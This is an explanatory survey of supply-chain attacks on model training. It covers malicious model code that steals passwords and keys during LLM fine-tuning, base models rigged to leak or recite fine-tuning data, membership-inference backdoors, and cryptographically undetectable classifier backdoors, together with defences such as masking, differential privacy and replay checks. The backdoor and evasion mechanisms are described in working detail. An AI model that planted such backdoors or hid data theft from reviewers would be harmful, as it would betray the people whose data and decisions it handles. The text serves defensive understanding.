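If the clinic distrusts toolkits, it might write its own training script and use only well-known libraries. But if it trains a downloaded language model, it may still have to run code from the model's publisher. A downloaded model consists of weights and a program that uses them to compute an answer. Standard libraries include this program for common designs, but some publishers ship their own, and their models will not load unless the user allows that program to run.

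In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, Nanjing University, April 2026), the attacker controls only this program. The data holder prepares the data, controls the training script and works offline, then offers the fine-tuned model as a service. The attacker sees only the text of the model's replies.

The attacker wants short strings such as passwords, access keys, phone numbers and card numbers. These are hard to steal by ordinary means because a language model tends to memorise text it sees often, and a key may appear only once. An existing attack that works through the weights alone recovered none of these strings in the same tests.

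During the clinic's fine-tuning, the malicious program scans the text passing through the model for patterns typical of secrets. It pairs each secret with a query that the attacker can reconstruct later, and adds a check value calculated from the secret. It then trains the model on these pairs, repeating each one several times, alongside the clinic's real task. The loss in the clinic's logs leaves out this extra training, so the curve looks close to normal. Once the service is running, the attacker sends the queries and uses the check values to tell real secrets from strings the model made up.

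Li and colleagues ran their main tests on a three-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta and counted a success only when both the secret and its check value were recovered exactly.

| Fine-tuning task | Planted secrets (approx.) | Recovered exactly | Loss in task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing program code | 170 | 98.38% | 1.0% |
| Answering medical questions | 400 | 100% | 2.4% |
| Writing subject lines for emails | 850 | 99.08% | 2.9% |

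Three larger models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, gave similar success rates.

The researchers planted these secrets themselves because public datasets have usually had their real ones removed. They inserted fake secrets at the density of private data in the email collection, about 0.37% of the text. They tested only the first stage, the scan, on naturally occurring secrets. In 18,302 emails from the energy company Enron that they had not used to design the rules, the scan found 98.86% of the sensitive strings. About 88% of what it flagged was sensitive, but for passwords and similar credentials the figure was only 27%. Nobody has yet shown the whole attack working on a company's real records, where false finds would take up some of the model's capacity to memorize real secrets.

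That competition matters because a model can memorize only so much. When Li and colleagues raised the share of secrets in the medical data to 0.68%, the attack recovered 67% of them from the small model. At 0.82%, it recovered only 17%. From a model with eight billion weights, it recovered 85% and 47%, respectively. Too many secrets can therefore overload the attack, though larger models can hold more.

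### What the two attackers need

| | GradLock | Malicious model code |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker supplies | The training toolkit, including the step that sets the starting weights | Only the program that defines the model |
| The data holder supplies | The data and the computers | The data, the computers, the training script and the other libraries |
| The attacker later needs | The weights | Text replies to queries |
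| What leaks | Whole pictures | Short secrets in text |
| If the weights stay private | The attack fails | The attack still works |

A clinic that publishes its classifier for other hospitals has reason to worry about GradLock. A clinic that puts an assistant on its website and guards the weights is protected against GradLock but not against the second attack. However, the type of code doesn't determine what access the attacker needs. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes tampered training code that makes a model store images and return them in response to queries, so an attacker can use a toolkit to steal data without ever seeing the weights.

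The clinic could notice the attacker's queries if it kept records of them and someone read those records. Li and colleagues calculate that, with training spread over eight processors, an attacker would need 882 queries to collect about 850 secrets. At 100 queries a day that takes nine days, and the queries all follow the same odd format.

### How far code review gets

Li and colleagues ran four automatic scanners over their malicious code, and none raised an alert. They then had two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, review the code 30 times in total, and neither model identified the theft in any review.

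The request to the AI was for a routine check of security, data integrity and good practice. It deliberately left out any mention of hidden behaviour, because an unsuspecting user wouldn't mention it either. In the one review that the paper prints, the AI rated the code that interferes with the gradients as high risk, but mistook it for a badly designed stability feature.

Review would probably work better if reviewers asked why code keeps copies of training text or alters gradients, since a program that defines a model has little reason to do either. The paper acknowledges that someone who traced by hand how data moves through the code might uncover the attack, but it did not test this approach or try an AI reviewer told what to look for. The evidence so far shows that routine review is not enough, but it does not rule out that more targeted review could work.

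### Defences that change what runs or what goes in

The most direct protection against the second attack is to run only standard model code. If a well-maintained library already includes the model's design, the clinic can load the weights with that library and refuse to run the publisher's program. Li and colleagues recommend limiting trust in such programs by default. With this approach, the clinic can't use a new design until someone independent has added it to a library. It also doesn't protect against a malicious training toolkit, which needs the same treatment separately.

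Removing secrets from the data works no matter who wrote the code. Before fine-tuning, a clinic can replace passwords and card numbers with blanks and cancel any keys it finds, but it is unlikely to catch everything. According to Li and colleagues, Canadian regulators reported in 2026 that sensitive information had remained in conversations used to fine-tune OpenAI's models, despite filtering and human review. Cleaning helps less with GradLock, because the scans themselves are the secret. The clinic can delete the names printed on them, but it needs the scans themselves for training.

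Differentially private training reduced the success rate of the second attack to zero at the one strength tested, but it also removed more than half of the improvement that fine-tuning was meant to bring. The malicious program runs in the same process and could switch the protection off, so the clinic would need to trust the model code before it could rely on this defence. Filtering the model's replies was a weak defence, since a safety filter let through 23% of the stolen secrets in plain text and 94% after the researchers had encoded them.

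Some organisations instead control what researchers can take out. Staff at trusted research environments check results by hand before releasing them, but *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, by Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, points out that nobody can do that for a model with millions of weights. UK LLC, which runs one of these environments, currently bars researchers from bringing AI models in or taking them out. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* treats a trained model that can give back participants' data as equivalent to the data. That rule is sensible, but it relies on the researcher to determine whether the model can do this, and a researcher with a tampered toolkit would answer no in good faith. The export procedure of the Eastern England SDE (2026), a regional health data environment, concentrates on what models reveal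 unintentionally. Of these rules, only a complete ban, though crude, would certainly stop GradLock.

### Checking a training run with other code

In principle the clinic could also repeat the training and check whether it gets the same model, but the two models will usually differ even if everyone is honest. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in the last digits from a + (b + c), and different processors add in different orders. These tiny differences grow over thousands of steps, so a mismatch between two runs doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

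Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed this obstacle by fixing the order of every operation. Anyone can replay a single training step of their 1.6-billion-weight language model on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. Training took about five times as long as with well-optimised standard software. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a scheme with less overhead that records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a random sample of steps. It added at most 19% to the training time of a model with about two billion weights.

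Both schemes were designed to catch a trainer who departs from the declared procedure, for instance by adding undeclared data. The clinic instead has an honest trainer running malicious declared code. A faithful replay of GradLock would reproduce the stolen pictures bit for bit, so the second run has to use code from an unconnected author. *SciCheck* (2026) comes closer to this because it compares gradient statistics with those from the verifier's own reference run, and the verifier could write the code for that run independently.

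Even with trustworthy code of its own, the clinic might still use the stranger's for the full training run, because its own version can be slow and plain if it is needed only for a short comparison. Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that such a comparison may be enough. During fine-tuning on medical questions, the hidden gradient was almost at right angles to the legitimate one, with a median cosine of 0.00054, and changed the rate at which the visible loss fell by a median of only 0.58%. That percentage is the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the two gradients' sizes, so the hidden gradient was roughly ten times as large as the legitimate one, which is too large a difference to be explained by rounding errors. The clinic could run both versions of the code on the same few batches, with the random choices fixed, and compare the gradients directly. Those batches would need to include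 some realistic fake passwords, because the malicious code adds nothing to the gradient until it has found a secret.

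## A base model built to give up the data it is later fine-tuned on

Suppose the clinic now runs only code it trusts: its own training script, a standard library, and that library's version of the model code. It takes only a file of weights from a stranger. Unlike malicious model code, this file cannot search the training data for passwords. But fine-tuning starts from those weights, so whoever chose them can influence how training will change them. Researchers call a base model altered in this way to give up its fine-tuning data a *privacy backdoor*.

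The adversary is the model publisher, or someone who uploads a doctored copy of a well-known model under a similar name. They set the weights before release and never see the clinic's data or take part in the fine-tuning. Afterwards, they either read the fine-tuned weights or can only query the model. Three groups described such attacks at about the same time in 2024. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) went furthest, with weights that capture single training records and keep them until the end of training.

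### How one training step can store a record

A neural network is made of small units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers x by its weights w, adds up the results, adds one more adjustable number b (the *bias*), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$h = \max(0,\; w\cdot x + b)$$

While the output is zero, training leaves the unit's weights alone. When it is positive, the unit "fires", and training changes it. Let g be the rate at which the loss rises as h rises, and η the size of the training step. The update is then

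$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g\,x, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta g.$$

The weights change by the input times some number, and the bias changes by that same number. Anyone who knows the starting values can therefore recover the input by dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias.

If a record is x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and the publisher has set w = (1, 1, 1) and b = −1.4, the total is 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1, so the unit fires. With g = 20 and η = 0.1, the multiple is 2.

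| | Before the step | After the step | Before minus after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 1, 1) | (0.6, −0.6, 0) | (0.4, 1.6, 1.0) |
| Bias | −1.4 | −3.4 | 2 |

Dividing (0.4, 1.6, 1.0) by 2 gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the exact record. A photograph works the same way with thousands of numbers.

Earlier attacks had used this arithmetic in *federated learning*, where several data holders train copies of a model and send their updates to a central server. A malicious server sees each update as it arrives, but in ordinary fine-tuning the attacker sees only the final model, and thousands of later steps would normally obscure the record. Feng and Tramèr solved this with a unit that fires once and then stays inactive. In the example, a second record (0.9, 0.6, 0.1) would have made the original unit fire, with an output of 0.2. After the step, the total is 0.54 − 0.36 − 3.4 = −3.22, so the unit doesn't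 fire and its weights don't change. No record with values between 0 and 1 can make it fire again.

This works only if g is large and positive. The publisher makes g large by connecting the unit to the model's output through a huge weight, so that firing pushes the model towards an essentially random answer. If that answer is wrong, g is positive and the unit shuts. With C classes, this happens with probability 1 − 1/C, or 90% for ten classes. If the answer is right, the unit opens wider instead, and later records are added to the first.

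The publisher also has to choose b so that some record in the dataset activates the unit, but two records in the same batch rarely do. In principle, a rough idea of the data is enough. In their experiments, Feng and Tramèr set these thresholds loosely from the fine-tuning data itself, to imitate a publisher who has a similar public dataset.

### From a toy network to working models

On a small network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, with 64 of these traps, most of the recovered images were indistinguishable from the originals. Transformers, the design behind most current models, are harder to set traps in. They split a record into pieces, such as words or patches of a picture, so a simple trap would catch one word from each of many sentences. Feng and Tramèr therefore built families of traps that respond to a summary of the whole record and to each piece's position in it, so that one family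 catches all the pieces of one record. They recovered recognisable grey-scale photographs from an image model, and some near-perfect questions with a few stray words at the end from the text model BERT.

The traps use capacity the model needs for its main task. On Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 classes, the rigged image model scored 82.6%, compared with 95.0% for the original. The published results also leave out fine-tuning runs that collapsed, on the reasoning that a victim would try again. A clinic that compared two base models would probably have picked the one without traps, though a publisher could hide the loss of accuracy by rigging a larger model.

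Newer traps may avoid that weakness. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a trap for federated fine-tuning that adds the same number to every feature inside the model. The next layer subtracts the average, which cancels the addition and leaves the model's answers unchanged. The trap recovered 59% to 79% of the training samples in general settings. It also worked with LoRA, which Feng and Tramèr had left for later work. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the base model and trains small added tables of weights.

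An attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to read a trap, so a clinic that keeps them private is fairly safe from this method. Feng and Tramèr recovered a picture using only queries, fewer than 10,000 of them, but from a small network that accepted any numbers they sent, while a chatbot accepts only text.

### A language model trained to recite

In May 2025 another group, Zhang, Sun and colleagues, described in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* a way to steal fine-tuning data from a chatbot that returns only text. The customer fine-tunes the model on pairs of queries and answers, which for the clinic might be patients' messages and doctors' replies. The attack recovers the queries. Zhang and colleagues consider these the valuable half, because anyone who has a good question can get an answer from a strong model. The clinic's queries would also contain patients' descriptions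 of their symptoms.

Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it further on the publisher's own query-answer pairs. The model learns to repeat a training query that starts with a given word when a secret instruction names that word. Other examples teach it to decline if no query starts with the word. The publisher mixes these examples with normal training so that the model stays useful. In a second version, reinforcement learning rewards each reply according to how much of a real query it reproduces from the beginning.

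Such a model can recite the clinic's queries as well as the publisher's. A chat model trained on whole conversations learns to predict users' messages as well as answers, although outsiders normally get only the answers. The extra training connects the secret instruction to whatever the model has learned about users' messages, including those it learns later when the clinic fine-tunes it. Zhang and colleagues checked this for queries beginning with "Please". They compared the distribution of the next word in the recited replies with the distribution the model had learned to predict for users' messages. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

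The experiments used two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. The publisher's data came from UltraFeedback, a public set of instructions. The customer's data was 5,000 examples from Dolly, another general set, or 5,000 from a finance set. None of the Dolly queries and only 0.28% of the finance queries also appeared in the publisher's data. The table gives the best match among ten replies, averaged over opening words that the attacker knew to be right. A score of 100 means the reply was identical to a training query.

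| Model | Weights (billions) | Dolly, unmodified | Dolly, backdoored | Finance, unmodified | Finance, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 23.5 | 49.4 | 19.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 27.4 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 29.8 | 81.5 | 28.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 38.2 | 76.5 |

A real attacker would have to guess the opening words, but this is easy because the 50 most common opening words in public datasets begin 88.5% of the Dolly queries and 96.4% of the finance queries. Under these practical conditions, the best attack recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word. When Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, they recovered 94.9% from the largest model.

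Unmodified models also leaked some queries. In a smaller test on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 15,000 replies revealed 39.6% of the Dolly queries when the model had the backdoor and 5.0% when it did not, though elsewhere the paper gives 9.1% for the unmodified model. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) improves on such plain requests, without any tampering, by comparing a fine-tuned model with its public base model.

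The attack needs a lot of traffic. At 2,000 replies per opening word, 50 words take 100,000 replies. The ideal case took 200 replies for every training query, or a million in total. The clinic would probably notice that much traffic on an internal assistant, but perhaps not on a busy public website. The replies also mix real queries with invented ones, and on average only 20% to 50% of a reply matched a real query.

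The method is also limited in what it can steal. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* points out that attacks of this type work only if the sensitive text happens to follow the right opening. This is a serious obstacle to stealing passwords, but not to stealing a patient's account of an illness.

### The setting that makes recitation possible

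A training example for a chatbot is a query followed by an answer. The software can count the model's prediction errors on both or only on the answer. If it counts errors on the query, training rewards the model for memorising the query. Zhang and colleagues used TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, with its default setting, which counted errors on both.

Leaving the query out, known as *masking*, almost stopped the attack. On the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and the Dolly data, the average match fell from 29.8 to 5.2 and the best of ten from 63.5 to 14.3. Both scores are lower than those of an unmodified base model fine-tuned without masking, which were 13.4 and 27.4. Masking therefore looks worthwhile even with a base model the clinic trusts. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset, and the paper does not report whether masking affected the fine-tuned model's usefulness.

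The default has changed for some customers. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for TRL version 1.12.0, the library counts only the answer when the dataset keeps prompts and completions in separate fields. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* already described this behaviour in 2025. But when the data is a chat log, stored as one list of messages, TRL still counts everything unless the user turns on a setting that restricts training to the assistant's messages. That setting also needs a chat template that marks the assistant's text, which TRL supplies automatically for well-known model families. A clinic that exports its conversations as chat logs and accepts the defaults is still exposed.

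Masking still lets the model learn the answers, and a doctor's reply often repeats what the patient wrote. Masking also doesn't stop Feng and Tramèr's traps, which captured whole inputs even though the loss in their experiments depended only on a class label.

### Finding out who is in the data

A hostile base model also makes membership inference far more reliable. If the clinic fine-tuned the model on patients with one disease, an attacker who learns that a patient's record was in the data also learns the patient's diagnosis.

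A second 2024 paper with the main title *Privacy Backdoors*, by Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, assumes that the publisher has a list of target records. For language models, the publisher makes the base model memorise all of them before release. Fine-tuning then strengthens the model's memory of the targets that are in the clinic's data and partly erases its memory of the others, so the attacker can use the model's confidence to tell the two groups apart. One experiment used a medical language model, real hospital notes, and invented records that linked made-up patients to rare diseases. With the attacker's test set to wrongly flag 1% of absent records as present, it detected 2.4% of the present records when the clinic fine-tuned an unpoisoned model and 93.3% when it fine-tuned a poisoned one.

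Detection also rose, from 4.9% to 87.4%, on a general set of personal details. Each of those records appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes them easier to memorise. Using LoRA reduced the poisoned model's detection rate to 32.6%. The attack also exposed similar records that were not on the publisher's list, with a detection rate of about 66%. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this reduces the attacker's need to know the targets in advance.

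The attack in *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses no such list. The publisher trains the base model on text of the same kind as the victim's, such as medical abstracts. During fine-tuning, the model then has little left to learn about the subject and soon starts memorising individual records. On PubMed abstracts, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the detection rate rose from 0.52% to 68.33% in one common form of fine-tuning. Both attacks use the model's numerical scores for a given text, so a service that returns only words gives them less information. However, Wen and colleagues still detected 44.8% of the targets when the output was restricted to the five most probable words.

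Membership inference has also improved against models that haven't been tampered with. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) detected 14.0% of training records at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with 1.8% for earlier methods.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The limit that differential privacy puts on a single record's influence has an exact definition. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

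$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The number δ is a tiny allowance for failure, which the following example omits.

Suppose D includes a certain patient's record and D′ does not, and let S be all the models for which an attacker's test for that record is positive. Suppose also that the test is positive 1% of the time when the record was not in the data. With ε = 1, it can be positive at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the time when the record was there, so a positive result is only weak evidence. With ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, and multiplying it by 1% gives more than 100%, which sets no limit. Applying the same inequality to the models for which the test is negative gives a limit of 99.97%, so the guarantee still permits a nearly perfect test.

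At each training step, the standard method, DP-SGD, picks a random batch, computes a gradient for each record, shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sums them, and adds random noise before updating the weights. The shrinking limits how much one record can affect the update, and the noise hides the remaining effect.

Many practitioners have accepted privacy budgets (ε) of 8 or more because the analysis behind ε seemed too pessimistic. It assumes that only the target record moves a particular weight, that it moves the weight as far as DP-SGD allows, and that the attacker sees every training step. Real attackers see only the finished model, and tests of such attackers had found much less leakage than the theory allows. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) says this gap may exist because the test attackers were weak or because the theoretical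 limit is too loose.

### Why a hostile base model uses up the safety margin

Feng and Tramèr showed that a publisher can create the pessimistic case on purpose. They designed a unit that activates strongly for one chosen record and stays inactive for all others. DP-SGD still shrinks that record's gradient, but the remainder goes to the unit's weights, which otherwise receive only noise. The record's updates add up over many steps, while the noise partly cancels out. After fine-tuning, the attacker submits the record and checks how much the model's scores have changed since release.

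For an attacker who sees only the finished model, the calculated leakage came close to the theoretical maximum. The demonstration used image networks with most of their weights frozen, and the publisher has to choose the target record in advance. But those conditions are realistic for someone who wants to know about one person.

This does not break differential privacy, because the guarantee covers any starting weights, including malicious ones, as *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) points out. That paper's own tests also came close to the guarantee's limit by choosing the worst starting weights. Users therefore can't count on practice being much safer than the guarantee. *It's Our Loss* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, showing that hiding the intermediate steps gives no extra privacy in general for non-convex losses, which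 neural networks have. A clinic that fine-tunes a stranger's model at ε = 8 should assume it gets only the very weak protection that ε = 8 guarantees.

A strict privacy budget does not prevent all leaks either. At ε = 0.05, Liu and colleagues extracted three targeted email addresses from a model fine-tuned on the Enron emails, but none when the base model had not been tampered with. Their attacker also had a published copy of the emails with the personal details removed. The addresses may have leaked because the differential privacy guarantee protects one record at a time, while an address can appear in many emails.

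The noise also costs a lot of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Llama model on 5,000 maths problems, with and without DP-SGD.

| Privacy budget ε | Maths problems solved | Best match among ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| No DP-SGD | 14.0% | 83.0 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 2.2% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 3.0 |

Training also took about 1.5 times as much time and memory. Even a privacy budget of 100, which guarantees almost no privacy, stopped the recitation. A little noise is evidently enough to keep the model from memorising whole queries, but an attacker who only wants to know whether one record was in the training data needs the model to memorise much less. The loss of accuracy might be smaller with more data, since each record would matter less, but a clinic with 5,000 examples could hardly use a model that had lost this much accuracy.

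### Checking the download

The clinic might test for a reciting model by asking it in various ways to repeat its training data. This worked when the publisher's secret instruction was an ordinary English sentence. A similar request in different words extracted 26.7% of the queries, against 4.6% from an unmodified model. When Zhang and colleagues used a meaningless string instead, the clinic's request extracted only 6.2%, while the publisher's own instruction still extracted 35.9%. The backdoored models did about as well as clean ones on a standard knowledge test, so testing general ability would not reveal the problem. Longer fine-tuning made the recitation more accurate, and rounding the weights to 8 bits did not stop it.

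A newer approach looks for traces in the weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) separated poisoned LoRA files from clean ones with 100% accuracy across three model families, without running the models. But LoRA files are small add-ons, while the attacks on the clinic alter the base model itself. A detector trained on known backdoors may also miss an unfamiliar one, and some backdoors provably evade every practical test.

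Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers release checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file, and that users insist on them. Checksums take little effort and would expose a doctored copy of somebody else's model, but they give no protection if the original publisher is the attacker.

The clinic has one advantage over an outside tester because it knows its own training data. It can compare every reply with the queries it trained on and block any reply that matches one word for word. Zhang and colleagues list such filters as future work. A publisher could try to evade such a filter by training the model to recite the queries in encoded form.

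## A bank that outsources the training of its loan classifier

The outsider in the cases so far wanted the clinic's records, but an outsider may also want to control what a model decides. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or rejects a loan based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. It passes the bank's held-out test, and the bank starts using it. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it find a tiny change to any application, such as different last digits in the requested amount, that gets the loan approved. The company sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would turn down.

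The adversary is the service provider, which sees the bank's data, runs the training and delivers the weights. After delivery, the provider needs no access to the bank's systems, because the provider's customers submit the altered applications themselves. Testing on held-out data does not expose the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never trigger it.

Researchers had already built such backdoors in experiments. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added a small fixed pattern to some training images and mislabeled them, so the model learned to associate the pattern with the wrong label. One of their models classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a sticker on it. Defenders then built scanners to detect the traces of such attacks, and attackers found ways to leave fewer traces. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a provider could plant a backdoor that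 no practical scanner would detect.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition uses three procedures. *Train*, the honest one, takes the bank's examples and returns a classifier h. *Backdoor* takes the same examples and returns a classifier h̃ and a key. *Activate* takes any application x and the key, and returns a very similar application x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite decision.

Let A be any program that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it finds the classifier suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A,

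$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \;\le\; \text{a negligible amount}.$$

"Efficient" means the running time of A grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the size of the problem. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n.

The backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if this holds for tests limited to submitting applications and observing the decisions. It is *white-box undetectable* if this holds even for tests with access to every weight. Here "black-box" and "white-box" describe what the bank's inspector can see, although elsewhere they usually describe the attacker's access.

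The bank cannot detect such a backdoor by measuring accuracy, because the definition of undetectability rules out any noticeable loss of accuracy. Efficient tests of robustness cannot detect it either. Suppose a training method guarantees that no small change to an application alters the decision. An undetectable backdoor for that method produces a classifier in which a small change to any application can alter the decision, yet no efficient test can tell it from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore regard their result as a serious obstacle to certifying the robustness of a finished model.

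### A signature in the last digits

Their simplest construction uses a *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret signing key can compute for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company takes a finished classifier h and adds a part that reads each application as a message followed by a signature:

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the decision } y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

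Here w is most of the application, y is one detail that encodes the wanted decision, and σ stands for the details that hold the signature.

A toy version can use RSA, a common signature method, with unrealistically small numbers. The classifier contains the public key, 33 and 3, and the company keeps the signing key, 7. Suppose the rest of an application and the decision "approve" are together converted to the code number 2. The company calculates 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33, and tells the applicant to ask for $20,000.29. The added part of the classifier calculates 29³ = 24,389, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. This matches the code number, so the classifier approves the loan. An applicant whose code number is 5 needs 14 instead, and seeing somebody else's 29 doesn't reveal that.

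Anyone could find the signing key by trial with numbers this small. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and finding one from the public key is believed to be infeasible. With keys that long, the bank could submit applications for years without hitting a valid signature. Even an inspector who reads the whole model cannot find an application on which h̃ and h disagree. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography requires at least this assumption.

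The backdoor is also *non-replicable*. Seeing many altered applications does not help anyone produce a new one, so the company's customers cannot compete with it.

But the construction is only black-box undetectable. An inspector who reads the weights may well recognise the part that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. The signature must also fit in the input. One widely used kind takes 512 bits, or about 154 decimal digits, which is too long for a loan form with five fields but fits easily in a scanned document or a photograph.

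### Tampering only with the random numbers

For a bank that does read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues built a second backdoor into a training method called *random Fourier features*. The training code first draws a large table of random numbers, which it never changes. Each row g of the table turns an application x into one feature, and training only has to find a weight w for each feature:

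$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The numbers bᵢ are random too. A positive total means "approve" and a negative one "reject".

Adding a half inside the inner brackets reverses the sign of the cosine. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Adding 1.5 or 7.5 has the same effect. The dishonest company picks a secret key k and draws each row g so that g·k is always very close to a whole number plus a half. When an applicant adds k to the application, every feature changes sign, so the total does too, and "reject" becomes "approve".

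The company otherwise trains the classifier honestly. It uses the bank's data and the agreed algorithm, and it can even show the bank the random numbers. If the bank plotted the rows as points, they would look like an ordinary round cloud from almost every direction. The points lie in thin parallel layers, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes", only along k.

Finding that direction is at least as hard as certain *lattice* problems, which involve finding unusually short steps between points in a regular, many-dimensional grid. Cryptographers use the same problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. If those problems are hard, the backdoor is white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero unless their total input is positive. Its security depends on the difficulty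 of *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting that a cloud of points is slightly stretched in a direction that involves only a few coordinates.

Hiding the backdoor this well has a drawback for the company. The key is the difference between x′ and x, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can alter any other application in the same way. A rejected applicant who reapplies with the "cleaned" version gives the bank both versions.

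Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). On inputs of 64 numbers, their backdoored model classified 68.8% correctly and a clean model 68.4%. The key reversed 87% of decisions at first, and 99.8% after they made the layers thinner. A false key reversed about half, as expected by chance. Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored and clean models.

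Planting the backdoor therefore takes only ordinary programming skill. The experiment gives much weaker evidence about how hard the backdoor is to find, because it used general-purpose tests that were not designed to detect a hidden direction. Collins and colleagues also warn that their inputs, of at most 128 numbers, may be too small for the lattice problems to be hard. The proof covers only the model, not the record of its use, and they point out that a bank with good logs might notice the same offset recurring in otherwise unrelated applications.

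### From "no test can tell" to "assume the risk"

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that for anyone using a classifier from an untrusted trainer, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A dishonest provider can deliver a classifier that no efficient test can tell from an honest one.
2. The bank can only run efficient tests.
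3. A test that gives the same results for honest and dishonest providers tells the bank nothing about which kind it has hired.
4. The bank has no other evidence about the training, which took place on the provider's computers.
5. So the bank can trust the classifier only as far as it trusts the provider.

The steps about what the bank can learn from tests are hard to dispute. The opening claim is easier to attack because its scope depends on what the bank can see. It covers every kind of model if the bank can only query the classifier. If the bank has the weights, the 2022 proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random features, which a bank would be unlikely to buy for an important task. The proofs also rely on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard, and they describe what happens as n grows, so they don't establish how large a real model has to be for the claim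 to hold.

An undetectable backdoor also matters only if the key lets its owner do something that other people cannot. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the random Fourier features backdoor does not meet this condition, because someone who has the model but not the key can efficiently do better than the key's owner. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

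If the outsider's method worked on backdoored models but failed on honestly trained ones, it could be used to tell them apart, which the proof rules out. The method must therefore also work on honestly trained models of this type, so these models were easy to fool before anyone tampered with them. The proof of undetectability still stands, but this construction no longer shows that a dishonest provider gains an advantage over other attackers who hold the weights. The signature backdoor does not have this problem, because using it requires the signing key.

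The claim that the bank has no other evidence is also disputable, because a bank can demand some evidence about the training. A bank that cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent it or make it useless.

### Undetectable backdoors in deep networks

Three papers from 2026 try to extend the white-box result to deeper networks. Bogdanov and colleagues have the strongest guarantee. Their backdoors are *statistically* undetectable, which means that even an inspector with unlimited computing power can hardly do better than guess. The guarantee has three conditions:

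- The network's first layer is a table of bell-curve random numbers that turns n inputs into a much smaller number m, and training leaves this table alone.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by more than a bounded factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

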